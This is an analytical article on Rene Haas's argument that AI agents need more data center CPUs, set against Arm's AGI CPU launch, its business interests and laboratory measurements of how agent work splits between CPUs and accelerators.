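# Rene Haas's argument that AI agents revive demand for data center CPUs

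## Haas's claim and the place of CPUs in an AI data center

Rene Haas is the chief executive of Arm, a British company that designs processors. For 35 years Arm sold designs rather than finished chips. Amazon, Nvidia and most smartphone makers pay to build processors on its technology. On 24 March 2026, at an event in San Francisco, Haas announced the first finished chip that Arm would sell itself, a data center processor called the AGI CPU. He justified it by arguing that AI agents require far more central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary programs, than chatbots do. AI agents are language models that run in a loop in which they plan a task, call on other software, read the results and continue.

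Haas said in his keynote that "people kind of thought CPUs were dead" because they believed that AI needed only specialised chips. He argued, according to Arm's transcript, that "You need more and more CPUs. Lots of them." In his account, CPUs did all the work of answering a search in the cloud before AI. Chatbots added a second kind of chip, the accelerator, which generates the answer as tokens (units of text, often parts of words) while CPUs carry the request in and the answer out. Agents send requests far faster than people do and run day and night, which he said means 15 times as many tokens per person. He compared the tokens to a truckload of dirt and the CPUs to the equipment that moves it. Agents also start jobs that accelerators cannot do, such as a payroll run. He estimated that a data center of a given power would now need four times as many CPU cores.

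Meta is the lead customer. In its press release, Arm (2026) described Meta as co-developer of the chip, which will work alongside Meta's own accelerators, and named eight more customers: OpenAI, the accelerator makers Cerebras, Positron and Rebellions, the network companies Cloudflare and F5, the software company SAP, and SK Telecom. Haas told investors the same day that he expected orders, not just trials, from every company named, according to Arm's transcript. On stage, Kevin Weil of OpenAI argued that agents need CPUs because they use tools inside containers (sealed-off environments for running software) and execute Python scripts, all of which happens on CPUs.

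Some customers on the list had reasons other than agents. SAP already runs its HANA database on Amazon's Arm-based processors and wants the same benefits in its own data centers, where some European data has to stay. F5 wants to use one code base for its cheap and expensive appliances. Mohamed Awad, who heads Arm's cloud business, gave both explanations in Arm's investor presentation. Haas also told investors that customers had pulled Arm towards the chip "even before the agentic stuff took off". Meta's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, said at the launch that Meta had met with Arm two to two and a half years earlier, after finding no CPU on the market that met both its performance and power targets. The trade publication The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* (2026) dates the request to about three years before the launch, while Haas told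 the newsletter writer Ben Thompson, in *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips*, that the talks about a finished chip took place around mid-2025. The list is good evidence that large buyers want power-efficient server CPUs, but weaker evidence that agents are the reason.

The "AGI" in the chip's name has no bearing on Haas's argument. The term usually stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. When a reporter asked how much to read into the name, Haas talked about branding and said it "just felt right" (Arm, 2026, transcript of press questions).

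### CPUs, cores and accelerators

A CPU works through a program's instructions, and it handles programs with many conditional steps well, such as opening a file if it exists or trying again if a database does not respond. It runs the operating system, reads and writes storage, handles network traffic and switches between many unrelated tasks. A server CPU contains many cores (the AGI CPU has 136), and each core can run its own program, so people in the industry often count cores rather than chips. Haas told Thompson he could imagine each core running its own agent, finishing the job and going to sleep.

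Accelerators give up most of that flexibility to do more arithmetic at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) contain large arrays of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers simultaneously. This suits language models, which consist mostly of very large tables of numbers called weights. To produce a token, the computer multiplies lists of numbers representing the text so far by one table after another. Multiplying a list of 10,000 numbers by a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes 100 million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. A CPU with about a hundred cores does them in a long series of small batches, while an accelerator does them in much larger batches.

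The steps around the arithmetic need a CPU, which starts the model, supplies it with data, schedules what runs next and sends out the answer. "Accelerators can't exist without CPUs", Awad told investors. Nobody who builds these systems disputes that they need CPUs, but there is disagreement over how many.

### Why CPUs had come to seem unimportant

For some years, AI data centers appeared to need few CPUs because of how models are trained. Training adjusts a model's weights over an enormous body of text, and the accelerators repeat much the same arithmetic for weeks or months. That leaves the CPUs to prepare the data, cut text into tokens, group it into batches and feed the batches to the GPUs, according to an August 2026 research note by Bank of America analysts, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *代理AI时代，CPU要和GPU“1:1”？* (2026). The analysts put the ratio at roughly one CPU for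 every four GPUs in training systems, and one for every two in inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Nvidia's Vera Rubin accelerator racks also hold one CPU for every two GPUs.

Spending moved to accelerators. By the bank's estimate they took 26% of data center spending on compute in 2021 and 85% in 2025, which left 15% for CPUs. These are shares of dollars, and an accelerator costs many times as much as a CPU, so they are a poor guide to the number of chips. Nor did the CPU market shrink. The same analysts have server CPU sales growing by 14% a year between 2022 and 2025, which over three years comes to about half as much again. Accelerator sales grew by 139% a year. Wong and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, are gloomier and describe server CPU revenue since 2023 as "relatively stagnant". On either account companies went on buying CPUs, but the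 growth was elsewhere. (Bank of America has a position here too: it recommends the shares of AMD and Nvidia, both of which sell server CPUs.)

People seem to have dismissed CPUs far more than the figures justified. The technology analyst Ryan Shrout wrote at the time of the launch that for three years every conversation about data centers had started and ended with GPUs. Haas told Thompson that he had had to explain to investors and journalists why anyone needed a CPU at all. He recalled them asking, "Can't the GPU run by itself?" and compared the idea to a kite with nothing to hang on to. Thompson remembered talking to somebody who had been adamant that GPUs should replace many CPUs and who was now selling CPUs too. These are anecdotes, and Haas gains if the opposing view looks foolish. He named no engineer who thought the CPU was obsolete. But it was reasonable enough to believe that CPUs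 no longer mattered much to investors, since accelerators were growing about ten times as fast.

### Three jobs for a CPU

At the press session, an analyst asked how a rack of CPUs would work with a rack of GPUs, since one would normally want the two chips on the same board. Awad described three uses.

The simplest is the head node, a CPU in the same server as a group of accelerators, which feeds them data and schedules their work. Rebellions and Positron plan to use the AGI CPU this way. Awad next described a dense rack of CPUs that sits beside the accelerators and manages agents. Software on this rack decides which model to call and gets what the agent requests from applications, tools and databases. Awad wants the rack close by so that it can dispatch jobs with little delay.

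Awad called the remaining use the control plane of the data center. Engineers normally reserve that term for the part of a system that directs traffic rather than carries it, but Awad used it more broadly. He said that agents run constantly and generate a great deal of traffic to applications and from there to networking devices, which raises CPU use in all of these places. Arm's press release lists a similar range of uses, from managing accelerators to hosting ordinary business applications. Futurum's *Arm’s $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design* notes that coordinating a whole site from its CPUs would be a change for companies, which have so far built AI data centers around the GPU.

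Awad did not say how the number of CPUs needed for each job depends on the number of accelerators, and the jobs differ widely. A server's design fixes how many head nodes it has, so the number of head nodes grows in proportion to the number of accelerator servers unless the design changes. The need for agent racks depends on how much work agents do between calls to the model. A company whose agents run long software tests after every few seconds of model time would need many such racks, while a company with a plain chatbot would need hardly any. The number of CPUs needed to handle agents' traffic to other applications is even less closely related to the number of accelerators. An agent that books a flight puts load on an airline's reservation system, which may be in another city and runs on CPUs that no one would count as part of an AI data center.

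### Arm's interest in the claim

Until 2026 Arm made its money from licences, which give customers access to its designs, and from royalties, a percentage of the price of each chip they sell. Its finance chief, Jason Child, used a hypothetical $1,000 chip to show investors how selling its own chips changes what Arm earns. If a customer builds the chip from Arm's CPU design, Arm collects about $50. If the customer starts from a compute subsystem, a larger block of the chip that Arm has assembled and tested, Arm collects about $100. If Arm sells the chip itself, it makes a gross profit of about $500.

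Selling its own chips also raises the most that Arm could earn from data center CPUs. Child estimated that royalties on the CPUs that large cloud companies design for themselves could bring Arm at most $2.4 billion a year, assuming every such chip used an Arm subsystem. He compared this with a data center CPU market of more than $100 billion in the fiscal year ending March 2031, of which Arm wants about $15 billion in chip sales. Those figures depend on the growth in CPU demand that Haas predicts.

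Arm would profit from that growth even if its own chip failed. Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion, Microsoft's Cobalt and the CPUs in Nvidia's racks all use Arm technology, so Arm earns money from many of the CPUs in AI data centers. SoftBank, the Japanese conglomerate that holds around 90% of Arm's shares according to The Next Platform, has a further interest in AI because it also finances companies that build AI models. In November 2026 Arm announced that Haas would become SoftBank's vice chairman on 1 December while continuing to run Arm, according to the press release in TechPowerUp's *Arm CEO Rene Haas Affirms Long-Term Commitment to Lead Company's Next Phase*.

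The new business has not yet brought in any revenue. Arm's revenue of $1.443 billion in the quarter to September 2026 came entirely from licences and related income ($773 million) and royalties ($670 million), as 凤凰网 reported in *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润降45%* (2026). Arm expects to make its first commercial deliveries of the AGI CPU between January and March 2027, and said it had grown more confident of selling up to $2 billion worth by March 2028.

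While arguing to Thompson that Arm's processors beat the x86 processors that Intel and AMD make, Haas asked himself aloud whether he had a biased opinion and answered, "Of course." He may still be right about agents, but his numbers need support from people who do not sell CPUs. Most of those who publish figures on the subject either sell CPUs or recommend the shares of companies that do.

### More CPUs, or more CPUs per accelerator

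"More and more CPUs" can mean a larger total or a higher ratio of CPUs to accelerators. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators and 50,000 CPUs. If it doubles both, it has 100,000 CPUs but the same ratio, and this could happen even if it runs no agents. If it instead keeps its 100,000 accelerators and buys another 50,000 CPUs to run its agents' tools, it also has 100,000 CPUs, but the ratio rises from one CPU for every two accelerators to one for each. Almost any kind of AI growth would raise the total, but only a change in the nature of the work or the design of the machines would raise the ratio.

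Haas shifts between arguing that total demand for CPUs will grow and arguing that each accelerator will need more of them. Thompson told him that a GPU has always needed a CPU to manage it but that agents might require vastly more CPUs, and asked whether this had been his thesis all along. Haas replied that Arm had instinctively thought so, but the reason he gave was the volume of tokens that CPUs have to distribute, "whether that's done by agentic input, human input, whatever the input is". That is an argument about total demand. If CPU work grows in step with tokens, and tokens grow in step with accelerators, the ratio of CPUs to accelerators stays the same. Awad also shifted between the two arguments in front of investors. He said that growth in accelerators was driving growth in other chips, and a few sentences later that CPU demand was rising because systems were becoming more agentic.

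The fourfold increase that Haas announced on stage is closer to a claim about the ratio. It refers to CPU cores per gigawatt of data center power, and he told Thompson that operators do not want to give up any accelerator power to make room for the extra CPUs. If they manage that, the number of cores per accelerator also quadruples. The number of CPU chips grows by less because newer chips have more cores. If each chip has twice as many cores, quadrupling the cores takes only twice as many chips.

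At the present rate of AI data center construction, CPU sales would rise whether or not Haas is right about agents. Testing his claim about the ratio of CPUs to accelerators therefore requires data on how much CPU work an agent causes for each unit of accelerator work, and how many CPUs buyers then install beside their accelerators.

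## Why agents would need more CPU work, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a function that miscounts the days in leap years. The agent consists of a language model, which runs on accelerators, and an ordinary program called the harness. The harness writes the model's prompt, runs the commands that the model outputs and keeps a record of the work. Bolin (2026), who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, described how it carries out these steps in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

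### One coding task, chip by chip

The harness first assembles the prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current folder and permissions, and the programmer's request. It then sends the prompt to OpenAI's servers. Both steps run on a CPU and take very little of its time.

A CPU in the model's server splits the text into tokens and queues the request with those of other users. The accelerators then process the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill, and produce the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* that during decode, the CPU has to check after every token whether the answer has ended and then start the accelerators' next round of calculations. Each round produces a token for every request in the batch, so the CPU does not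 repeat all of this work for each user.

The server turns the new tokens back into text and returns it to the harness. Here the text contains a tool call, a command to open the file with the faulty function. The harness runs the command on a CPU, adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model's next answer contains an edit, and the answer after that contains a command to run the project's tests.

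The tests run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a bad command can do little damage. For a large project, this can be the heaviest CPU step by far, since the sandbox may have to compile the program and run thousands of tests on several cores. Meanwhile, the accelerators do no work for this programmer, though they can serve other users. The harness then sends the test results to the model, and the loop continues until the model writes a message with no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that.

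Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the work the same way in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*. They assign routing, retrieval, prompt building, tools and the checking of results to the CPU, and only the model itself to the GPU. They add that in a well-designed system, the CPU runs tools and prepares the next prompt while the GPU is still generating. This overlap shortens the wait without changing how much work each chip does.

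### Keeping the accelerators supplied

CPUs handle retrieval as well as tool calls. If the agent needs a company's internal documents, a CPU has to search an index, fetch the matching passages from storage and move them across the network before the model can use them. According to Arm's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), running code needs fast individual cores, retrieval needs memory bandwidth, and tool calls need networking and storage.

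Codex also adds CPU work by sending the whole conversation again at every step. The new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the server can reuse the accelerators' cached results for that part and process only what is new. Chung and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, cite studies of agent sessions in which cached results cover more than 95% of each step's input. But before the common serving programs can look up those results, a CPU must split the entire conversation into tokens again. So the CPU's work per step grows as a session gets longer, while the accelerators' prefill work stays about the same.

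This raises the CPU's share of an agent's work even if the agent runs no tools. In the most extreme cases that Chung and colleagues tested, with long conversations and large batches, cutting text into tokens took up to about 80% of the time before the first token of the answer. That figure leaves out the decode phase, which is mostly accelerator work. Better serving software might remove much of this CPU work by saving the tokens from earlier steps and reusing them.

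Too few CPU cores can leave accelerators idle. When Chung and colleagues gave servers with four or eight GPUs only one more core than they had GPUs, some requests timed out, and others waited up to seven times as long for their first token as they did with plenty of cores. Arm's *CEO Keynote*, the slides for Haas's launch speech, illustrates the same problem with a drawing of 28 requests queuing at an overloaded CPU while two GPUs wait at 0% utilization, though the drawing is not a measurement. The problem is cheap to fix, because a core costs far less than a GPU and the Georgia Tech tests used at most eight cores per GPU. Keeping accelerators supplied therefore justifies a decent head node, but not whole racks of extra CPUs.

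### Haas's reasons, one at a time

Haas said at the launch that, as agents become mainstream, "all of the work required to make that happen is CPU-bound" (Hertz, 2026, *Arm Releases First-Ever Silicon Product to Solve Agentic AI Challenges*). Taken literally, this is wrong, because accelerators generate the tokens, as the same article explains. Haas has given several more specific reasons, but they do not all support the same conclusion.

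**More tokens to distribute.** Haas told investors that "LPUs generate tokens, CPUs distribute the tokens", according to Arm's transcript. An LPU, or language processing unit, is a kind of accelerator. Just sending the tokens out takes little CPU work. A token is about four characters of English text, so a GPU that handles 7,500 tokens a second handles about 30 kilobytes of text a second, less than a high-quality music stream. Packaging the tokens into messages increases the amount of data several times over, but it is still very little for a server. Scheduling takes more CPU work, as the Georgia Tech tests show.

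The larger problem is that this CPU work grows in proportion to the accelerators' work, so more tokens do not by themselves change the CPU capacity needed per accelerator. Haas came close to this point when he told the investors that the two kinds of chip "work in tandem". A faster accelerator does need more CPU capacity beside it because it produces more tokens, but that applies to chatbots as much as to agents.

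Haas said in the keynote that with agents the number of tokens per human will "go up 15x, if not greater", according to Arm's transcript. The slide behind him read "Agents query >15x tokens of humans". The spoken claim is about all the tokens that a person causes, directly or through agents, while the slide compares an agent with a person. The slide gives no source. It is also unclear from either version whether the count includes the earlier conversation that an agent resends at every step. This matters because accelerators need far less computation to process repeated input than to generate new output.

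A data center with one gigawatt of power can generate only as many tokens as its accelerators allow. If each person now uses 15 times as many tokens, the data center can serve a fifteenth as many people, or the company has to build 14 more like it to serve the same number. Either way, each data center needs no more CPU cores than before. The increase in tokens per person therefore cannot explain Haas's estimate that a gigawatt will need four times as many cores. That would require more CPU work per token or accelerators that produce more tokens per watt. Haas has since become less definite about the multiplier. At the Computex trade show in June, he called it "a hard number to predict" and said he did not know whether it was four, six or eight to one, according to the transcript *COMPUTEX 2026 Arm CEO Rene Haas* (2026).

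**Agents can run through the night.** People use chatbots mostly while they are awake. Running agents overnight adds to the total work, but much of the extra work would fall in hours when both accelerators and CPUs have spare capacity, so a company could do more with the machines it already owns. Haas also said at Computex that "agents beget agents", meaning that agents start other agents. This too multiplies model work along with CPU work, and it changes the ratio between them only if the additional agents use tools more heavily than the original ones.

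**One core per agent.** Some evidence supports the picture Haas gave Thompson, in which one core is enough for one agent. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026), Adiletta, Ji and colleagues recorded an agent's work on 39 command-line tasks and replayed it on an Intel desktop processor, with the same model answers and tool calls each time. Going from one core to four shortened the median task by only 3 to 5%, and going to eight brought no clear further gain. When they ran one agent on each core, the agents began to slow each other down at four agents, because cores share parts of the chip such as cache memory.

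Some work benefits from more cores. Adiletta and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which increasing the cores from two to eight cut delays 13-fold on a question-answering test. Where one core is enough, agents may not each need their own, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, and its core can run other agents' jobs in the meantime.

**Tool work.** Unlike the previous reasons, tool use adds CPU work that a chatbot does not cause. Kevin Weil of OpenAI gave this reason on stage when he talked about containers and Python scripts. Haas's payroll example also involves tool work. Ami Badani of Arm made the same case in GamesBeat's *Arm unleashes new agentic AI designs*, listing calling tools, accessing databases, retrieving information and managing other agents as work that happens on the CPU.

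If an agent called the model 20 times, and each call needed the same CPU and accelerator work as one chatbot reply, both kinds of work would grow 20-fold and their ratio would not change. The ratio can shift towards CPUs only through work between the calls, such as compiling, testing and searching, or through repeatedly splitting text into tokens. This is a much better argument than Haas's comparison of a dump truck to a load of tokens, although he gave the comparison more prominence.

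### When the ratio rises

A simple formula shows what has to change. Let *C* be the CPU work in an average task, measured in core-seconds. One core working for 30 seconds does 30 core-seconds of work, and so do ten cores working for three seconds. Let *G* be the accelerator work in the same task, in accelerator-seconds. If a company completes *N* tasks a second, it needs *N* × *C* cores that are busy all the time and *N* × *G* accelerators that are busy all the time. No real machine is always busy, so the company has to divide each number by the chip's utilization, the share of time in which it is doing work. *N* then cancels out:

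cores per accelerator = (*C* / *G*) × (accelerator utilization / CPU utilization)

Growth in the number of tasks alone does not change the ratio of CPUs to accelerators, because the number of tasks cancels out. The ratio rises if each task needs more CPU work per unit of accelerator work, or if CPUs sit idle more of the time relative to accelerators.

The numbers in this example are invented. Each task takes 30 core-seconds and 6 accelerator-seconds, and the company starts by handling 10 tasks a second.

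| Situation | Accelerators | CPU cores | Cores per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always busy | 60 | 300 | 5 |
| Accelerators busy 60% of the time, CPUs 20% | 100 | 1,500 | 15 |
| As above, with accelerators twice as fast | 50 | 1,500 | 30 |
| As above, with 20 tasks a second | 100 | 3,000 | 30 |

The ratio triples between the first two rows although the tasks are the same. It then doubles when the accelerators become twice as fast, because the company needs fewer accelerators but the same number of cores. The company buys more cores only if it uses the faster accelerators to do more work, as in the last row. The ratio and CPU sales can therefore each rise without the other.

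A high number of cores does not always mean many chips. Each AGI CPU has 136 cores, so a system with 30 cores per accelerator would need about one CPU for every four or five accelerators. Bank of America's analysts estimate that today's systems for running models have one CPU for every two accelerators. Whether a company must buy more CPUs therefore depends on how many cores its current CPUs have and how much of their capacity is free.

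Agents can also lower the ratio, because they give the accelerators more work. *KAIROS* (2026), a paper on the power use of agents, cites measurements in which agents used a hundred to a thousand times as much energy as single answers from a model. It finds that the GPUs running the model still use the most power, even though CPUs run the tools. A model that reasons for longer before each tool call increases *G* without changing *C*.

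### Why waiting time is misleading

Accelerators process many requests together in a batch. Estimating *C* and *G* by timing how long an agent waits for its tools and for the model would therefore give a badly wrong figure for the accelerators.

Figures from *Blink* (Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2026) show the size of the error. In its test, a small language model on one Nvidia H100 GPU received seven requests a second. An average answer had 463 tokens and a new token arrived every 13 milliseconds, so each user waited about six seconds. But the GPU was serving about 43 requests at once. If it keeps up with seven requests a second, each request uses only a seventh of a second of its time, or 0.14 accelerator-seconds.

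An agent that made 20 such requests would wait two minutes for the model and use less than three accelerator-seconds. Suppose its tools kept one core busy for 30 seconds. The tools would take only a fifth of the total time, but the agent would use about ten core-seconds for every accelerator-second. Larger models usually run on several accelerators at once, so their *G* is higher and this ratio is lower. Waiting agents' conversations also take up accelerator memory, which can leave room for fewer requests in a batch.

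Timing the tools can be misleading as well. A tool that waits 20 seconds for a website uses almost no CPU time, while a test suite that runs for 10 seconds on eight cores uses 80 core-seconds. In the experiment by Adiletta and colleagues, the average task spent about 25 seconds outside the model on a single core, so its CPU work cannot have been much more than 25 core-seconds, which is close to the invented figure of 30. The median was only 11 seconds, so a few long tasks account for much of the total. The experiment does not give a value for *G*, because the researchers replaced the model with recorded answers and artificial delays.

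*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) reports that tools running on the CPU took up to 88% of the total time in some agent tasks. This is strong evidence that faster tools would speed up those agents, but it also doesn't show how many cores to buy for each accelerator.

If the 43 requests batched on that H100 each came from a different agent, and each agent kept its own core while it waited, the GPU would need 43 idle cores, plus more for the agents whose tools were running. Sharing cores among agents would remove most of that need. Haas's argument therefore implies a large number of CPUs mainly if operators use them inefficiently.

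### Where the tools run

The formula counts cores regardless of who owns them. That is a serious gap in the case for more CPUs in AI data centers, because much tool work happens elsewhere. Codex alone runs tools in three places, as Bolin describes. The command-line version runs its commands on the programmer's own machine. OpenAI's servers provide the web search. Other tools, such as the weather service in Bolin's example, connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to outside software, and can run on anyone's computers.

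If the leap-year agent runs on a laptop, the laptop's CPU opens the file and runs the tests. OpenAI's CPUs still cut text into tokens and schedule the model, but that may be a small part of the CPU work. If 28 of the 30 core-seconds in the invented example run on the laptop, OpenAI's ratio at equal utilization falls from five cores per accelerator to one core for every three accelerators. The programmer may not have to buy anything, since most laptops have spare cores.

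OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Haas cited in his keynote as an example of the boom, became popular partly on people's own computers. In early 2026, enthusiasts rushed to buy Mac Minis, Apple's small desktop computers, so that they could run the agent day and night. Many connected it to a model in a distant data center. The agents ran constantly, as Haas said, but the additional CPUs were in people's homes, so they did not raise the number of cores per gigawatt of data center. Arm still benefits, because Apple's processors use its architecture.

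Agents can also create work for other businesses' servers. Haas said at Computex that Snowflake, Salesforce and ServiceNow, which all sell business software over the internet, were developing agents. A customer database that an agent queries at one of these companies may run far from any accelerator, like an airline's reservation system. Some of this work is not new, because the programmer would have run the tests without an agent and a sales assistant would have looked up the customer by hand. Only the additional tests and queries count as growth, though agents may well run many more of them.

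The case for CPUs in an AI company's own data center is strongest when the company hosts the whole agent. OpenAI also offers Codex as a cloud service, and Weil's containers need machines to run on. Hosting lets an agent keep working after its user closes the laptop, and it lets a company run a thousand agents for a customer who owns one computer. AI companies also need their own sandboxes to train models on agent tasks. How fast the ratio rises therefore depends partly on how much of each agent's work AI companies choose to host.

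### Whether other chips could take over

Accelerators and network processors might take over some of the CPU's work. *Blink*, the system that Siavashi and colleagues built, takes this furthest. In an ordinary server, the CPU receives each request, decides which requests to process together and starts every round of calculations. *Blink* instead uses a SmartNIC, a network card with its own processors, to receive requests and write the input directly into the GPU's memory. A program that runs permanently on the GPU does the scheduling. Once the system is running, the server's main CPU has no part in producing tokens.

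*Blink* produced up to 2.1 times as many tokens a second as three widely used serving systems and used up to 48.6% less energy per token. This result is difficult to reconcile with Haas's statement to Thompson that managing and scheduling tokens was "a CPU task purely".

Defenders of the CPU can fairly reply that *Blink* only serves the model. It does not compile programs, run Python scripts or query databases, the jobs that set agents apart from chatbots. Some tools run well on GPUs, but an agent may call any program a person might use, and nearly all of that software is written for CPUs. Network cards also contain general-purpose cores, often Arm's. Nvidia builds its BlueField network processors on Arm technology, and Arm's Mohamed Awad told investors that Arm was "all over the data center", including in networking equipment and storage devices, according to Arm's transcript. Arm may therefore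 still collect a royalty when work moves from a server CPU to a network card, even if Intel or AMD loses a sale.

The CPU capacity that *Blink* frees may be the greater threat to CPU sales. Operators often leave the CPUs in accelerator servers partly idle, because other programs on the same CPU slow the model down. When Siavashi and colleagues ran a heavy file-compression job beside an ordinary serving system, the serving system's output fell from 7,475 tokens a second to 1,961. In another test they reserved six cores for the GPU, the minimum in Nvidia's guidance, and output still fell by about 16%. *Blink*'s performance barely changed when other programs used the CPU. An operator with such a system could run agents' tools on CPUs it already owns instead of buying a separate rack. In the invented example, raising CPU utilization from 20% to 60% would cut the ratio from 15 cores per accelerator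 back to five.

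## Laboratory measurements of CPU time in agent tasks

Several research groups have run agents on test machines and timed each step. *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj, Wang and Krishna, 2025) describes the experiment that people cite most often for the claim that agents need more CPUs. Wang works at Intel, which sells server CPUs, and Raj, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, did the work during an internship there. The revised version of the paper, renamed *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, uses different machines and gives different numbers.

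### Five agents on two machines

The researchers chose five agents that use different kinds of tools. Haystack searches a large collection of text and passes what it finds to a model, which writes an answer. A web agent built with LangChain software searches the web, shortens the pages with a summarizing program and then calls the model. ChemCrow looks up chemistry papers. Toolformer, a small model, sends calculations to the online calculator WolframAlpha. SWE-Agent edits code and runs commands, much like the agent that fixes the leap-year function.

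The timings in the table come from the first version of the paper, which used a 48-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia B200 GPU. The energy figures come from the current version. They cover dynamic energy, which is the energy a chip uses beyond what it uses when idle, and the ranges run from one request at a time to 128.

| Agent | Time in the first version | CPU share of dynamic energy in the current version |
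|---|---|---|
| Haystack | 84.5–90.6% in retrieval | 61% |
| Web agent | Up to 4.2 s searching and up to 3.5 s summarizing | 42–57% |
| ChemCrow | 4.0–10.1 s in literature search, out of 12.6–18.8 s | 35–60% |
| Toolformer | 1.4–1.7 s in WolframAlpha, 1 s in the model's first pass | 11–18% |
| SWE-Agent | 43.8–78.7% in commands | 10–33% |

For the current version, the researchers timed the agents on two machines. One has a 64-core CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU. The other has a 72-core Nvidia Grace CPU, which uses Arm technology, and a faster GPU, the H200. Retrieval took 81 to 89% of Haystack's time. SWE-Agent's commands took 25 to 38% of its time on the slower GPU and up to 65% on the faster one. The model took 88% of Toolformer's time on the slower GPU and 77% on the faster one.

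The results for the five agents do not support a single figure for agents in general. The SWE-Agent result matters most for Haas's argument because OpenAI's Kevin Weil described coding agents at Arm's launch. SWE-Agent also shows the largest gap between the CPU's shares of time and energy. On the machine with the H200, commands took up to 65% of the time, but the CPU used only 10 to 16% of the dynamic energy with up to eight requests at once. Waiting for a disk or a website adds to the CPU's time but uses little extra energy. The CPU's share of energy rose to 33% at 128 requests, so heavy use does shift work towards the CPU.

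Some of the tool time did not involve the test machine's CPU. WolframAlpha runs its calculations on its own computers, and ChemCrow's searches wait for the websites that hold the papers. The first version describes all of this as tool processing on CPUs, which may be literally true, although other organizations own those CPUs.

### The 90.6% figure

Arm promotes the AGI CPU with the claim that 90.6% of agentic latency comes from CPU operations, which it credits to Georgia Tech. That figure is the highest result for one agent, Haystack, in the first version of the paper. Arm omits the words "up to" and Intel's part in the research. Red Hat, a software company, gives the range as 50 to 90% and names Intel.

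Haystack spent so long on retrieval because Raj and colleagues had it compare each question with every entry in a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. This took six to eight seconds, and a model then wrote the answer in less than half a second. Many search systems save time by checking only the most promising part of a collection, but the researchers chose the exhaustive method because an earlier study had found that it led to more accurate answers. They ran it on the CPU because the collection was far too large for the GPU's memory. The current version uses a 115-gigabyte collection.

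They also gave the web agent a summarizing program that runs on the CPU instead of a language model on the GPU, because language models sometimes invent facts in summaries and GPU time is expensive. These choices are defensible. But they picked CPU tools in order to examine CPU bottlenecks, so their results cannot show how common those bottlenecks are.

The models in the current version were small as well, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights). A larger model does more arithmetic for every token. Replacing Haystack's model with one that took eight seconds to answer would cut retrieval's share of the time from about 90% to about half, without changing the search.

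### Why a faster GPU raises the CPU's share

Raj and colleagues mainly found that a faster GPU moves the bottleneck to the CPU. Suppose an agent spends 38 seconds running tools and 62 seconds running the model. If a new GPU runs the model three times as fast, the model takes 21 seconds and the tools' share of the total time rises from 38% to 65%. The tools still do the same work, but an operator needs more CPU cores to keep the faster GPU busy.

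This supports Haas's argument, as long as accelerators improve faster than CPUs. The evidence from the two machines is a little weaker than it looks because their CPUs differ as well as their GPUs. Toolformer gives the cleanest comparison, since WolframAlpha's computers do the tool work whichever machine runs the model. Its share of time spent outside the model rose from 12% to 23%.

In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) at Korea University and Microsoft Research Asia tested the same idea without changing the CPU. They recorded an agent's exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and replayed them with the model's delays at their original length, doubled and tripled. On coding tasks, going from two cores to eight made the agents 1.88 times as fast with the original delays, but only 1.09 times as fast with tripled delays. A slower model spreads out the tool calls,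 so fewer of them compete for the CPU at any moment.

Higher load can also shift the bottleneck from the CPU to the GPU. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Alibaba and ByteDance, examined ten agent applications, including one that operates a desktop computer. When that agent's GPU served one request at a time, each token took 7 milliseconds and the desktop tools took most of the time. When the GPU served four requests together, each token took 30 milliseconds and the model became the bottleneck. Since operators normally batch requests, timing one request on an otherwise idle GPU can exaggerate how much the CPU slows an agent.

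In five of the ten applications, tools and other parts outside the model took at least as much time as the model. Their share was over 70% for the desktop agent and 90% for an agent that does machine learning research. The research agent's tools run scientific simulations in containers that have their own GPUs, so a large share of time outside the language model can be a reason to buy more accelerators rather than CPUs.

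### Queues, and what scheduling can recover

CPU shortages are clearest when many requests arrive together. On the first version's machine, the web agent and SWE-Agent completed hardly any more work per second with 128 simultaneous requests than with 64. The web agent had more jobs than cores, and its average summary time rose from 2.9 to 6.3 seconds. The model also slowed, from 2.6 to 3.9 seconds. Haystack reached its limit earlier, at about 32 requests, because its searches competed for the disk and for the CPU's cache, a small, fast memory. More cores would probably have helped the web agent much more than Haystack.

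Raj and colleagues then changed only the order of the work, splitting 128 requests into two groups of 64 and running one group after the other. The median completion time fell from 11.2 seconds to 5.3 for the web agent, from 43 to 22 for Haystack, and from 65 to 38 for SWE-Agent, because the first group no longer had to wait for the second. The last requests finished at about the same time as before, so the machine did not complete more work overall. But the new schedule used only three quarters of the CPUs, leaving the rest free for other work.

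The current version adds a scheduler that sets separate limits for requests that mainly need the CPU and those that mainly need the GPU, so a queue for one chip no longer blocks requests for the other. On a third machine, with only 16 cores, the median GPU-heavy request finished up to ten times as fast, but total output rose by at most 6%.

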